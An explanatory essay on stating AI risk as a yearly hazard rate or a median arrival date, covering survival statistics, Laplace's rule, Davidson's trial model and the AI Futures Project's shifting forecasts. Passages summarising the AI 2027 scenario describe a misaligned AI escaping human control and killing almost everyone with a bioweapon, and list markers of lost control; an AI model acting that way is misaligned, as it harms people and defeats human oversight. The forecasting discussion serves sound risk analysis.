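# AI Risk as a Current Hazard Rate or a Predicted Date

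## Two ways to say when an AI catastrophe might come

Warnings about an AI catastrophe usually give either a date or a rate. The date is the year in which a forecaster expects a dangerous capability or the disaster itself. The rate is the chance that the disaster happens in the coming month or year. Both belong to the statistics of how long things last before they fail. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, traces that field to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who needed to set profitable premiums. Writers on AI disagree about which number the public and governments should hear first, and some would start with neither.

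The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, has used both a predicted date and a hazard rate. Its first major release, according to its *About Us* page, was AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario with the date in its title. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprinted newspaper column, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director and a former governance researcher at OpenAI, as predicting that AIs would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". The group's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes rules for American AI companies. One option is a law that specifies no year and holds each company below 1 percent existential risk per month, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects.

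Yet the same document later returns to dates in its discussion of when regulation should start. The writers' median estimates for a milestone called Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The document therefore gives a rate for the ruin of humanity but dates for the automation of coding. This mismatch is common and causes considerable trouble.

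### Rates, dates and the life table

Human mortality is the most familiar example of how rates relate to dates. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) applies the 2024 death rates for each age to a hypothetical group of 100,000 Americans, starting from birth. Of these, 84,133 reach age 65 and 43,776 reach 85.

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. For a newborn in this table, it is 84 percent at age 65 and 44 percent at age 85. Cumulative risk is its complement, the probability that the event happens before a stated date. Someone who has already reached 65 has a cumulative risk of about 48 percent of dying before 85.

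Annual risk is the probability that the event happens within the next year, given that it has not happened yet. For the same 65-year-old, the annual risk of death is 1.27 percent. This figure excludes people who died earlier, such as at 50. A doctor could truthfully tell this patient that the chance of dying is about one in eighty over the next year, or about even over the next twenty.

If the period is shortened from a year to an instant, annual risk becomes the hazard rate, h(t), which is the rate at which the event occurs at a given moment, given that it has not yet occurred. NIST compares it to a car's speedometer. A reading of 45 miles an hour gives the car's speed now, but the car may not cover 45 miles in the next hour, because the driver may brake or accelerate. The hazard rate can likewise change from one moment to the next.

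To convert a hazard into a probability, one adds up the hazard over time and then corrects for the fact that the event can happen only once. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives an example in which the hazard of AI catastrophe stays at 0.01 a month for a year. The twelve months add up to 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's risk counts only if no catastrophe has happened in an earlier month. For comparison, an 88-year-old American has roughly an 11 percent chance of dying before turning 89.

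Gan also separates two sources of the danger, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State risk accumulates with time spent in a condition, such as having a given model in use. Step risk comes from making a transition, such as training a stronger model, however long the transition takes. A monthly figure suits state risk well but step risk less well, because a month with no advance at the frontier adds no step risk, while a month with two big advances adds twice as much as a month with one.

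A date forecast is usually based on a median date, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. In the life table, half the group has died shortly after the 83rd birthday. The table calculates this date from 2024's death rates by assuming they stay fixed, though no child born in 2024 will live under those rates for 83 years.

People who give dates in AI forecasts often don't say what the dates mean. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a note posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, discusses this ambiguity. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary.) The writer first assumed that a "two-year timeline" meant an average waiting time. But if there is any chance that AGI never arrives, the average is infinite or undefined. The writer guesses that most people mean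 the median, which forecasting sites such as Metaculus report.

An event that might never happen can still have a median date, as long as the chance that it ever happens is at least 50 percent. Everyone dies, so a life table always has a median age at death. Someone who puts the total chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent, over all of future time, has no median date for it but can still state an annual risk. This may partly explain why forecasters give dates for capabilities, which most of them expect eventually, and rates for disasters, which many of them think will probably not happen.

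Medians for AI also change faster than the figures in a life table. Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), three months after the group published the model behind its forecasts.

The last term, nowcast, comes from economics. It means an estimate of a present quantity that nobody can yet observe directly, made from partial and recent data. The Atlanta Fed's *What Is GDPNow* describes the standard example, a running estimate of American economic growth for a quarter that has no official figure yet. The model estimates 13 components of output from data such as construction spending and trade, adds them together, and revises the total whenever new data arrive. The Bureau of Economic Analysis later publishes the official figure, which shows how far off the nowcast was. A nowcast of AI risk would estimate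 today's hazard from the evidence available now.

### Four events that share one number

All of these terms apply to any event, so a number is nearly useless until its author names the event. Writers on AI risk often conflate four events: the arrival of AGI, the loss of human control over AI, mass death, and human extinction.

Either a rate or a date can be used to forecast both the arrival of AGI and a catastrophe. In a model that Tom Davidson published in 2021, which Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains in pictures, each calendar year is a new trial at building AGI, with the same unknown probability of success. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises a scenario that gives a date for catastrophe. In it, a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could move against humans "as early as 2030", once it has automated enough of the economy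 to survive without them. The 2027 in the title is therefore not the scenario's forecast year for catastrophe.

"Arrival" can refer to several different milestones. In the worked example that the AI Futures Project uses for its monthly limit, a year and a half of full-speed progress separates Automated Coder from an AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Two forecasters can therefore give dates eighteen months apart and disagree only about which milestone counts as arrival.

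Loss of control is harder to identify. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which is clear enough for a mathematical model, but in practice control could be lost gradually. The AI Futures Project lists some points at which one might say it has been lost: when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own datacenter, when the US government can no longer shut down the leading AI companies, or when more than a billion people are dead. The group prefers the early markers because governments may have lost the power to intervene long before the late ones. It concedes that the early markers are somewhat vague and may be harder to agree on.

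"10 percent this year" means a one-in-ten chance of very different outcomes, depending on the event being forecast. If the event is the arrival of AGI, a machine can do most of the thinking that people do for a living by next December, with everyone still alive and governments still in charge. If it is loss of control, people can no longer stop the machines, though nobody need have died and most of the public might not know. Mass death would be worse than any war in history, and extinction would kill everyone.

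Anyone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance must give mass death at least 10 percent, because extinction includes mass death, but mass death can happen without extinction. Loss of control and mass death can happen together or separately. People could kill on a vast scale with an AI that obeys them perfectly, and an AI beyond anyone's control could leave most people alive.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how easily even a careful writer can mix up the arrival of AGI with the doom that might follow. Its title begins *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* and goes on to say the same of doom, given AGI. Multiplying the two upper limits gives a chance of at most 1 percent that AGI arrives this year and leads to doom, though the doom might follow at once or decades later. Another participant put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than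 1 in 10,000. The two people's disagreement could be almost entirely about the arrival of AGI, and a single combined figure for doom would hide that.

### What a bare p(doom) leaves out

The popular name for such a combined figure is p(doom), the probability a person gives to a catastrophe from AI. People share these numbers in interviews and on social media, often without stating the event, the time horizon or the condition.

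*There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, an essay on the same forum, and its comments contain examples of all three omissions. The essayist complains that "doom" covers many different outcomes, and notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI ever kills everyone. One commenter recalls that the philosopher Toby Ord's influential estimates were for the period up to 2100. Another says that most current discussions concern the next ten years or less. Someone who thinks that today's language models will not lead to AGI, but that real AGI will be hard to align, can without contradiction hold a high p(doom) for 2100 and a low one for 2030.

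The missing condition may do the most damage. One commenter wants p(doom) split into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. Another points out that the usual figure does not depend on anything people decide to do about the risk, as though it were a constant of nature like Planck's, when effective regulation might bring it down a long way. A usable statement would need all the parts: say, a 20 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI before 2050, if AGI arrives by 2035 and governments pass no new laws. (The numbers here are only an illustration.)

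Unlike p(doom), a rate or a date specifies the time horizon. An annual risk covers one year, and a median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance of having happened. The forecaster still has to say what the event is and what the forecast is conditional on.

### The positions

The first way is to lead with a date, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues did in AI 2027. On this view, forecasters help governments most by telling them roughly when a given capability will exist and how uncertain that estimate is.

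The second way is to lead with the current risk. Scott Alexander, who helped write the final version of AI 2027, describes this approach in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* on Astral Codex Ten. He asks readers to treat a warning as a reminder of a risk that is small at any given time and "adds up to a high-probability eventually". He uses the example of an actuarial table. If a pundit wrongly predicts that an old dictator will die this year, that gives nobody a reason to reject the table's estimate of the dictator's risk of death.

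The third option is to lead with neither number. The essayist who objects to p(doom) would give explicit probabilities only to listeners who are used to them, and would tell everyone else in ordinary words that the technology is unproven and a gamble with their lives. A commenter adds that explaining how a development raises or lowers the risk is more convincing than adjusting a figure that seems arbitrary.

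A person can hold more than one of these views, as Alexander's part in AI 2027 suggests, and the disagreement is mostly about what to say first. Part of it is about evidence: whether published estimates yield a yearly risk that anyone should rely on, whether today's risk can be measured when no official figure will ever arrive to correct the nowcast, and how audiences respond to a date or a percentage. Another part is about accountability. If a forecaster says the risk is 3 percent a year, a year without a catastrophe hardly helps show whether the true figure was 3 percent or zero. A forecaster who gives a date can also change it later. People also disagree about what a legislature could put into law, such as a deadline for having safeguards ready or a limit on the risk a company may run each month.

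## Converting an arrival date into a yearly risk

Someone who says that AGI is five years away usually means a median of five years. The median alone doesn't determine the chance that AGI arrives in the next twelve months, which could be 17 percent or below 1 percent depending on how the forecaster spreads the probability over the years. Given the full distribution, the risk for each year is simple to calculate.

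### From a distribution to a hazard

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability for every possible arrival date. Let f(t) be the density of arrival times, so that the chance of arrival within a short interval dt after time t is f(t) dt. The hazard rate is this density divided by the probability that the event is still to come:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

S(t) shrinks at the rate f(t), because every arrival removes a case from those still waiting. The hazard is therefore the proportional rate at which S(t) shrinks. Since S(t) is 1 today, adding up these proportional losses gives

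S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the area under the hazard curve from now until t. In Gan's example, a steady hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over twelve months. The annual risk for the year beginning at time t is 1 − S(t + 1)/S(t).

The conversion works in both directions. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the density, the survival function and the hazard function each determine the whole distribution and differ only in what they emphasize. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) uses the same formulas for animal deaths. It mentions the naked mole-rat, a mammal whose hazard hardly changes with age.

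A median carries much less information. S(t) is one half at the median, so a five-year median means only that the cumulative hazard over the next five years is ln 2, or about 0.693. All of that hazard could fall in the final year, and the median doesn't determine the hazard in year six.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Ord, includes Kokotajlo's probability distribution for the arrival of an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord divides it by American presidential term: 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after, and 24 percent for everything later. If the AI has not arrived when the next term begins, 72 percent of the probability remains, so the chance of arrival during that term is 35 out of 72, or 49 percent. If it has still not arrived when the following term begins, the chance for that term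 is 13 out of 37, or 35 percent. Averaged over the years in each term, the annual risk of arrival is roughly 11 percent until January 2029, 15 percent for the next four years, and 10 percent for the four after that. The hazard rate rises and then falls, which cannot be worked out from Kokotajlo's median year, 2030, alone.

Two dated probabilities are much more useful than one because they show how the yearly risk changes over time. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster gives Automated Coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. The probability that it has not yet arrived falls from 40 to 20 percent over those five years, which means an average annual risk of 12.9 percent. Before 2030, the same forecast implies an average of more than 20 percent a year. The group now makes all its forecasts on the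 condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The yearly figures therefore depend on that condition too, and would be lower if a government slowed development.

### Three forecasts with the same median

Imagine three people who all say "five years" and mean the median.

One person thinks AGI needs a single insight that could come on any day, so the hazard is constant. Another thinks AGI needs a fairly predictable amount of further work, so arrival is very unlikely at first and then increasingly likely. This view can be described by a Weibull distribution with shape 3, whose hazard grows with the square of time. A Weibull with shape 1 has a constant hazard, and one with a shape below 1 has a falling hazard. The last person has no idea whether AGI is nearly finished or extremely hard. For this person S(t) = 1/(1 + t/5), and the hazard falls because each year without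 AGI makes it more likely that AGI is extremely hard.

| | Constant hazard | Rising hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| S(t) | exp(−0.139t) | exp(−0.693(t/5)³) | 1/(1 + t/5) |
| h(t), per year | 0.139 | 0.0166t² | 1/(5 + t) |
| Risk in year one | 12.9% | 0.6% | 16.7% |
| Risk in year five, if the event has not happened | 12.9% | 28.7% | 10.0% |
| Risk in year six, if the event has not happened | 12.9% | 39.6% | 9.1% |
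| Chance of arrival within ten years | 75% | 99.6% | 67% |
| Median wait after five years without the event | 5 years | 1.3 years | 10 years |

The figures for year one differ by a factor of thirty. By year six the order has reversed, and the person whose year-one risk was close to zero has by far the highest figure.

The last row uses a method that Ord describes, in which the median remaining wait is the time the survival curve takes to fall from its present height to half that height. For the falling forecast, S(t) is one half at year five and one quarter at year fifteen, so after five quiet years the median remaining wait is ten years.

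### Dates that keep receding

A forecaster who said "five years" five years ago, and says "five years" again today, looks as though they have learned nothing. If the forecast had a constant hazard, though, they have no reason to say anything else. The median date moves back by a year for every year that passes, as it does for a radioactive atom, whose half-life is always the same however long it has already lasted. (When Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, and again in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, writes of a "hazard rate", he means the rate at which an agent fails during a task, which does not measure danger to people.)

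With the falling forecast, every quiet year pushes the median date back by two years. With the rising forecast, the first quiet year pushes it back by about five days, and all five together by 1.3 years. The date slips under all of these forecasts, but at different speeds. Someone who starts with the rising forecast and moves the date back by a full year every year has abandoned that forecast.

Years that pass without the event cannot make a forecaster's median date earlier, because they only rule out the earliest dates. A forecaster who moves to an earlier date must have other evidence or be using a different definition of the event.

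Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median for AGI moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in December 2022. (The earliest figures are rough reconstructions.) It stayed at 2027 until January 2025, then moved to December 2030 within a year. If "2027" means the middle of that year, his median was about four and a half years away in December 2022, two and a half years away in January 2025, and almost five years away in January 2026. The first and last figures are close, as they would be under a constant hazard, but the wait changed in between, and Kokotajlo gave reasons for the change, chiefly an argument about how much separates good benchmark scores from real AGI. His colleague Eli Lifland's forecast moved from 2031 to 2035 in the nine months after April 2025, a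 larger shift than nine months without AGI would explain. Lifland cites corrections to the group's model and early results from its replacement. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

Part of the apparent slip came from newspapers that compared a mode with medians. The AI Futures Project complains that several articles compared the modal (single most likely) year behind AI 2027 with the project's later medians. A distribution's mode and median can be far apart. In Kokotajlo's distribution, which Ord divides by presidential term, the mode is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27 percent.

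### Why quiet years lower the estimate

The forecast hazard can fall even if nothing in the world is getting safer. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the annual risk of some event is fixed, but thinks it equally likely to be 20 percent or 1 percent. The best estimate for the first year is the average, 10.5 percent. If five years pass without the event, the 20 percent figure becomes less plausible, because the chance of that happening is only 33 percent at the higher risk, compared with 95 percent at the lower one. The estimate drops to 5.9 percent. After ten years without the event it is 3.0 percent, though the true risk has not changed. The estimate can never drop below 1 percent, the lowest rate the forecaster thought possible.

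Ord proves a general version in which the hazard is constant but unknown, and equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum. Averaging the possible survival curves gives a curve whose hazard falls roughly as 1/t. His example is a radioactive isotope with an unknown half-life. The isotope becomes no more stable over time, and only the observer's expectations change.

This matters a great deal when anyone extends a yearly figure over a long period. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two ways of extending a 5 percent annual risk of nuclear war. If the 5 percent is fixed, like the bias of a coin, the chance of a century without nuclear war is 0.6 percent. If it is a first estimate that should fall as peaceful years go by, the chance is 17 percent. With inputs the writer considers more realistic, the risk of nuclear war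 over the century is 76 percent with a fixed rate and 57 percent with an estimate that falls.

This reassurance depends on how fast the true hazard grows. Ord finds that if it grows as a power of time, as in the rising forecast above, the estimated hazard still falls in the long run, provided the forecaster is uncertain enough about the true hazard's scale. If the true hazard grows exponentially, this long-run fall disappears. Someone who believes that the danger from AI doubles with every generation of models can therefore accept the mathematics and still take little comfort from a series of uneventful years.

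### Laplace's rule and its flaws

Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known formula for this kind of learning. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of failure, and assumed at first that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After N trials without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is then 1/(N + 2).

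In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson applies Laplace's rule to AGI and then explains why it shouldn't be used this way. He counts from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually considered the start of AI as a field. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20 percent chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. His later post *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* makes the same point by applying the rule to the Gherkin, a London tower finished in 2003, which gives the building a 50 percent chance of collapsing in its first year.

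The forecast also depends on the length of a trial, though it shouldn't. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. The one who treats the decade as a single trial puts the chance of another quiet decade at 67 percent, while the one who counts ten yearly trials gets 52 percent. Sevilla and Erdil propose a continuous-time formula instead. After T years without the event, the chance of another t years without it is 1/(1 + t/T), so the second quiet decade has a 50 percent chance. With T equal to 5, the formula gives the falling forecast in the table, which is what someone would believe after five quiet years if they knew nothing else. Like Laplace's rule, the formula tends to exaggerate the risk, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that it performs worst when the record is short and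 there is good reason to expect a long wait.

### Davidson's yearly trials

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but replaces Laplace's even odds with something more sensible. His model needs four inputs: the date when serious attempts began, the definition of a trial, the probability of success on the first trial, and a number that controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. He calls this number "virtual successes", as though the forecaster had already seen that many successes before starting. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures with v virtual successes the chance for the next trial is

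1 / (N + n/v)

In an example from Epoch AI, an initial estimate of 1 in 100 is followed by 100 failures. With one virtual success, the estimate halves to 1 in 200, but with ten it drops only to 1 in 110, because ten virtual successes represent much greater confidence in the starting figure.

For yearly trials, Davidson starts in 1956, uses one virtual success and sets the first-trial probability at 1 in 300. Sixty-four failures reduce this to 1 in 364, or 0.27 percent a year, which implies a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. The failures have little effect because the starting probability was already low, whereas under Laplace's rule they account for nearly all of AGI's apparent unlikelihood.

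The result therefore depends almost entirely on the 1 in 300. Davidson chose it by looking at ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and how long famous mathematical conjectures stay open (about 1 in 170 open conjectures is resolved each year). He considers all of these arguments fairly weak and would accept anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Over that range, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 1.5 to 8.9 percent.

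The model also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that later years should have a better chance because technology improves. The assumption looks especially odd if the attempts are dated from antiquity, since, as Epoch AI observes, it gives the ancients the same yearly odds of building AGI as people today. Davidson deals with this by giving early years less weight. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Their yearly chance starts much lower, but after a few decades their results come within a factor of two of those of his main model, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain must allow that there might be only one.

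Counting something other than years also avoids the objection. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work that AI researchers have done, the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4 to 8 percent. If it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system, the estimate rises to 15 percent. Both quantities have grown so fast that many more trials fit into the same years. Davidson's final estimate gives 30 percent weight to each of the three definitions of a trial and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI can never exist. The result is 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100.

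The more damaging objection is that the model ignores how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is getting there, which many people would call the best evidence available. Davidson listed this weakness himself and thought at the time that it made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were then nowhere near AGI, but now it makes them too low. Kokotajlo, who does use such evidence, has an annual risk of arrival of about 11 percent, forty times what the yearly trials give. The model is still a useful check on anyone who thinks that decades of failure prove AGI is far off, but it is a poor source for this year's figure.

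### From arrival to catastrophe

Everything so far concerns the arrival of AGI. To get a yearly risk of catastrophe, a forecaster needs two more quantities: the probability q that AGI leads to catastrophe, and the distribution of the delay between them. Let a(i) be the probability that AGI arrives in year i, and d(k) the probability that a catastrophe, if one comes, follows k years later. Then the probability of catastrophe in year n is

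q × [a(1)d(n − 1) + a(2)d(n − 2) + … + a(n)d(0)]

Dividing by the probability that no catastrophe has happened before year n turns this into an annual risk.

If q is 20 percent, a figure chosen for illustration, and any catastrophe happens in the same year AGI arrives, the three forecasts with a five-year median give a first-year risk of catastrophe of 2.6 percent (constant), 0.1 percent (rising) and 3.3 percent (falling). If any catastrophe instead comes exactly two years after AGI, each forecast gives zero risk for the first two years and the same probability as before in the third. Someone who expects AGI soon and thinks it extremely dangerous can therefore put the present risk very low if they expect a long delay. The AI 2027 scenario includes such a delay.

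Once AGI exists, the annual risk no longer depends on the forecast of its arrival, only on q and the delay over which q is spread. The risk may therefore jump from almost nothing to several percent even if nobody has changed their mind about q or the delay.

The value of q may itself depend on the date. If AGI comes later, researchers may by then have solved alignment, meaning that they can reliably make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks, in which whichever event comes first prevents the other or makes it harmless. With separate hazards for catastrophe, h_c, and for a complete solution to alignment, h_a, the probability of catastrophe by time t is

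∫₀ᵗ h_c(u) exp(−H_c(u) − H_a(u)) du

The exponential is the probability that neither has happened yet. The risk of a nuclear war or engineered pandemic that ended AI development would add another term to the exponent, lowering the risk from AI because the other catastrophe could happen first.

Comparing median dates is misleading because both dates are uncertain, and the event with the later median can still come first. Suppose the median is 30 years away for catastrophe and 35 for alignment. If both hazards are constant, alignment comes first 46 percent of the time. If both rise as in the Weibull forecast, it comes first 39 percent of the time. These calculations treat the two events as independent, which is doubtful because faster progress in AI could bring both forward.

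Finally, the catastrophe may never happen. Ord notes that the usual definition of a hazard rate requires the cumulative hazard to grow without limit, which makes the event certain eventually. If the cumulative hazard levels off instead, S(t) levels off above zero. For someone who puts the total chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent, the cumulative hazard can never exceed 0.223. A steady risk of 1 percent a year would reach that limit in about 22 years, so anyone who holds both estimates must expect the annual risk to fall and should be able to explain why. The estimated total chance should also shrink as years pass without a catastrophe. If half of the 20 percent falls in the next ten years and no catastrophe happens in that time, the remaining chance is 10 out of 90, or 11 percent.

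### Today's hazard and a century's average

Figures for a whole century need the same care. A comment under *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century. That would be 0.18 percent a year if the risk were spread evenly over a hundred years, but Ord did not spread it evenly. Most of the risk comes from AI systems that nobody had built when he made the estimate.

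The average is compatible with very different risks today. If the hazard were 0.02 percent a year for the first thirty years, it would need to be about 0.25 percent a year for the remaining seventy to reach a total risk of one in six. If all the risk fell within one fifteen-year period, it would be about 1.2 percent a year during that period and close to zero before and after.

The distinction also matters when judging a policy's benefits. If governments halted AI development tomorrow, they would immediately remove only the part of today's hazard that comes from current development. Existing nuclear weapons, for example, would be as dangerous as before. The larger benefit would come from preventing later risks, which an estimate of today's hazard leaves out.

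## The case for forecasting a date

Laws, safeguards and trained specialists take years to produce, so a government preparing for AI has to look past the next twelve months. It might fund a four-year program of safeguards that must be ready before AGI arrives. Under the three forecasts with a five-year median, the chance of finishing in time is 57 percent with a constant hazard, 70 percent with a rising one and 56 percent with a falling one. These chances are fairly close, although the forecasts differ by a factor of thirty on the risk in year one. When a project takes about as long as the median wait, a planner can roughly estimate its chance of finishing in time from the median alone.

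The current annual risk can badly mislead the same planner. Under the rising forecast, it is only 0.6 percent in year one, so the planner might put the program off, but it reaches 28.7 percent by year five. Kokotajlo's own forecast at the end of 2025 was somewhat similar. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the group's forecasting method, he gave a 9 percent chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026. A steady 9 percent a year would put the median in 2033, but his medians were late 2029 for Automated Coder and December 2030 for AGI, which implies that he expected the yearly chance to climb.

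Anyone can guess a date, just as they can guess a percentage. But people who hear a date tend to ask what has to happen first, and a forecaster who answers properly ends up with some kind of model. The AI Futures Project argues that a written model lets readers see which trends and guesses produce the date, and replace the guesses they dislike. The group admits that many of the inputs to its own model are intuition, and doesn't want anyone to trust it completely.

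### Why AI 2027 is a story

In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 podcast interview, Lifland explains why his group wrote a scenario. Many people had warned that AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like. A concrete story gives critics specific events to dispute, helps people who broadly agree decide what to work on, and feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument. *AI 2027* calls its task impossible but compares it to the US military's war games about Taiwan. The group also hoped that public predictions, and public disagreement with them, would let people judge years later who had been right.

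In the story, AI agents speed up AI research through 2026. In early 2027 they come close to fully automating coding, and China steals the leading American company's best model. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, follows within about a year. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and in 2030 its AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, it slows down for a few months and humanity survives. Lifland says the group wrote two endings partly because a single ending might have made the group look more confident than it was.

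The title uses 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when the first draft began in early 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, according to Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because it would have been "annoying to change". Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" version of events, faster than the team's medians but too plausible to rule out.

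Detailed scenarios tend to reach AGI earlier than their writers' median forecasts. If the path to AGI has ten steps, each with a 10 percent chance of a year's delay, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will include no delays, but the chance that all ten steps go on time is only 35 percent. Always picking the most likely outcome also leaves out surprises. In Lifland's example, an extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, so the chance of at least one in three years is about two in three. He thinks AI 2027 probably had too few such events.

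### From coding tests to an arrival date

The group's distribution for Automated Coder starts from measurements by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on coding tasks and gives the same tasks to AIs. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time, though a stricter version requires 80 percent. The best AI's 50 percent horizon was about 14 hours when Lifland recorded the AXRP interview, and he guessed that it had been around 2 hours a year earlier. At that pace, it doubles about every four months.

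The easiest forecast would extend this trend to whatever horizon seems long enough to replace human programmers, and read off the date. The AI Futures Project tracks the trend against effective compute instead of calendar time, because the pace of research could change. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the leading AI, multiplied by a factor for improvements in software and data. It could grow more slowly if companies run short of chips, money or researchers, or faster if AIs do more of the research.

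The forecaster then has to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland thinks it 90 percent likely that successive doublings will get easier. He reasons that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve must eventually shoot upward. He also thinks that an AI able to do a hundred-year task would need few new skills for a five-hundred-year one. In the group's model each doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the progress that the previous one took, with progress measured on a logarithmic scale of effective compute. If the first doubling takes D, then infinitely many take

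D + rD + r²D + … = D/(1 − r)

An infinite horizon is only ten times as far away as the next doubling if r is 0.9, but a hundred times as far if r is 0.99. At 0.99, the curve looks like an ordinary exponential for a long time.

A forecaster also has to decide what horizon is enough for Automated Coder. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his median guess for the required 80 percent horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, the AI Futures Project reported. If horizons grow exponentially and double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

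Since these inputs are uncertain, the group runs the model many times, drawing each input at random from the range the forecaster considers plausible. Each run produces an arrival date. If Automated Coder arrived by the end of 2029 in 40 percent of the runs, the model's cumulative probability for that date would be 40 percent. The forecasters then adjust the result by judgment. In December 2025 the model's median was late 2030, but Lifland set his own at mid 2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He gave a 10 percent chance of arrival by mid 2027 and a 10 percent chance of no arrival before 2085.

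This complex method depends on a few guesses. Lifland himself considers the shape of the curve and the required horizon its biggest weaknesses. When Kokotajlo tried a plain exponential, with his other inputs unchanged, his date for Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. A plain exponential with the faster doubling time of recent models gave 2030.

In its next update after April 2026, the group added measures that depend less on these choices. Its favorite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If today's uplift is only 1.2, the wait is 33 months. That is the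 top of the range METR found in one study, though METR thinks the study's figures were too low. This large disagreement about today's uplift moves the date by a year, much less than the five years by which the shape of the time-horizon curve could move it.

### The revisions

The group has changed its medians repeatedly since it published AI 2027. In the table, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a later milestone than Automated Coder.

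| Date of forecast | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | – | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | late 2029 | 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 | about mid 2029 | about mid 2033 |

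The dashes are there because the group adopted Automated Coder as a milestone only in December 2025. Before that, it forecast a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding standard, for which Lifland's median in April 2025 was 2030. Comparing that with his later forecast of 2032 for the easier Automated Coder milestone understates how far he moved.

The later forecasts at the end of 2025 came mostly from corrections to the model. With Lifland's central inputs, the new model's date for the superhuman coder was five years later than the old model's. According to the AI Futures Project, about two of those years came from expecting AI to help less with research before that milestone, partly because the old model had a bug. Revised inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments require each added about a year.

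The forecast dates moved earlier in April 2026 because METR's trend had sped up and programmers were using coding agents much more. The AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

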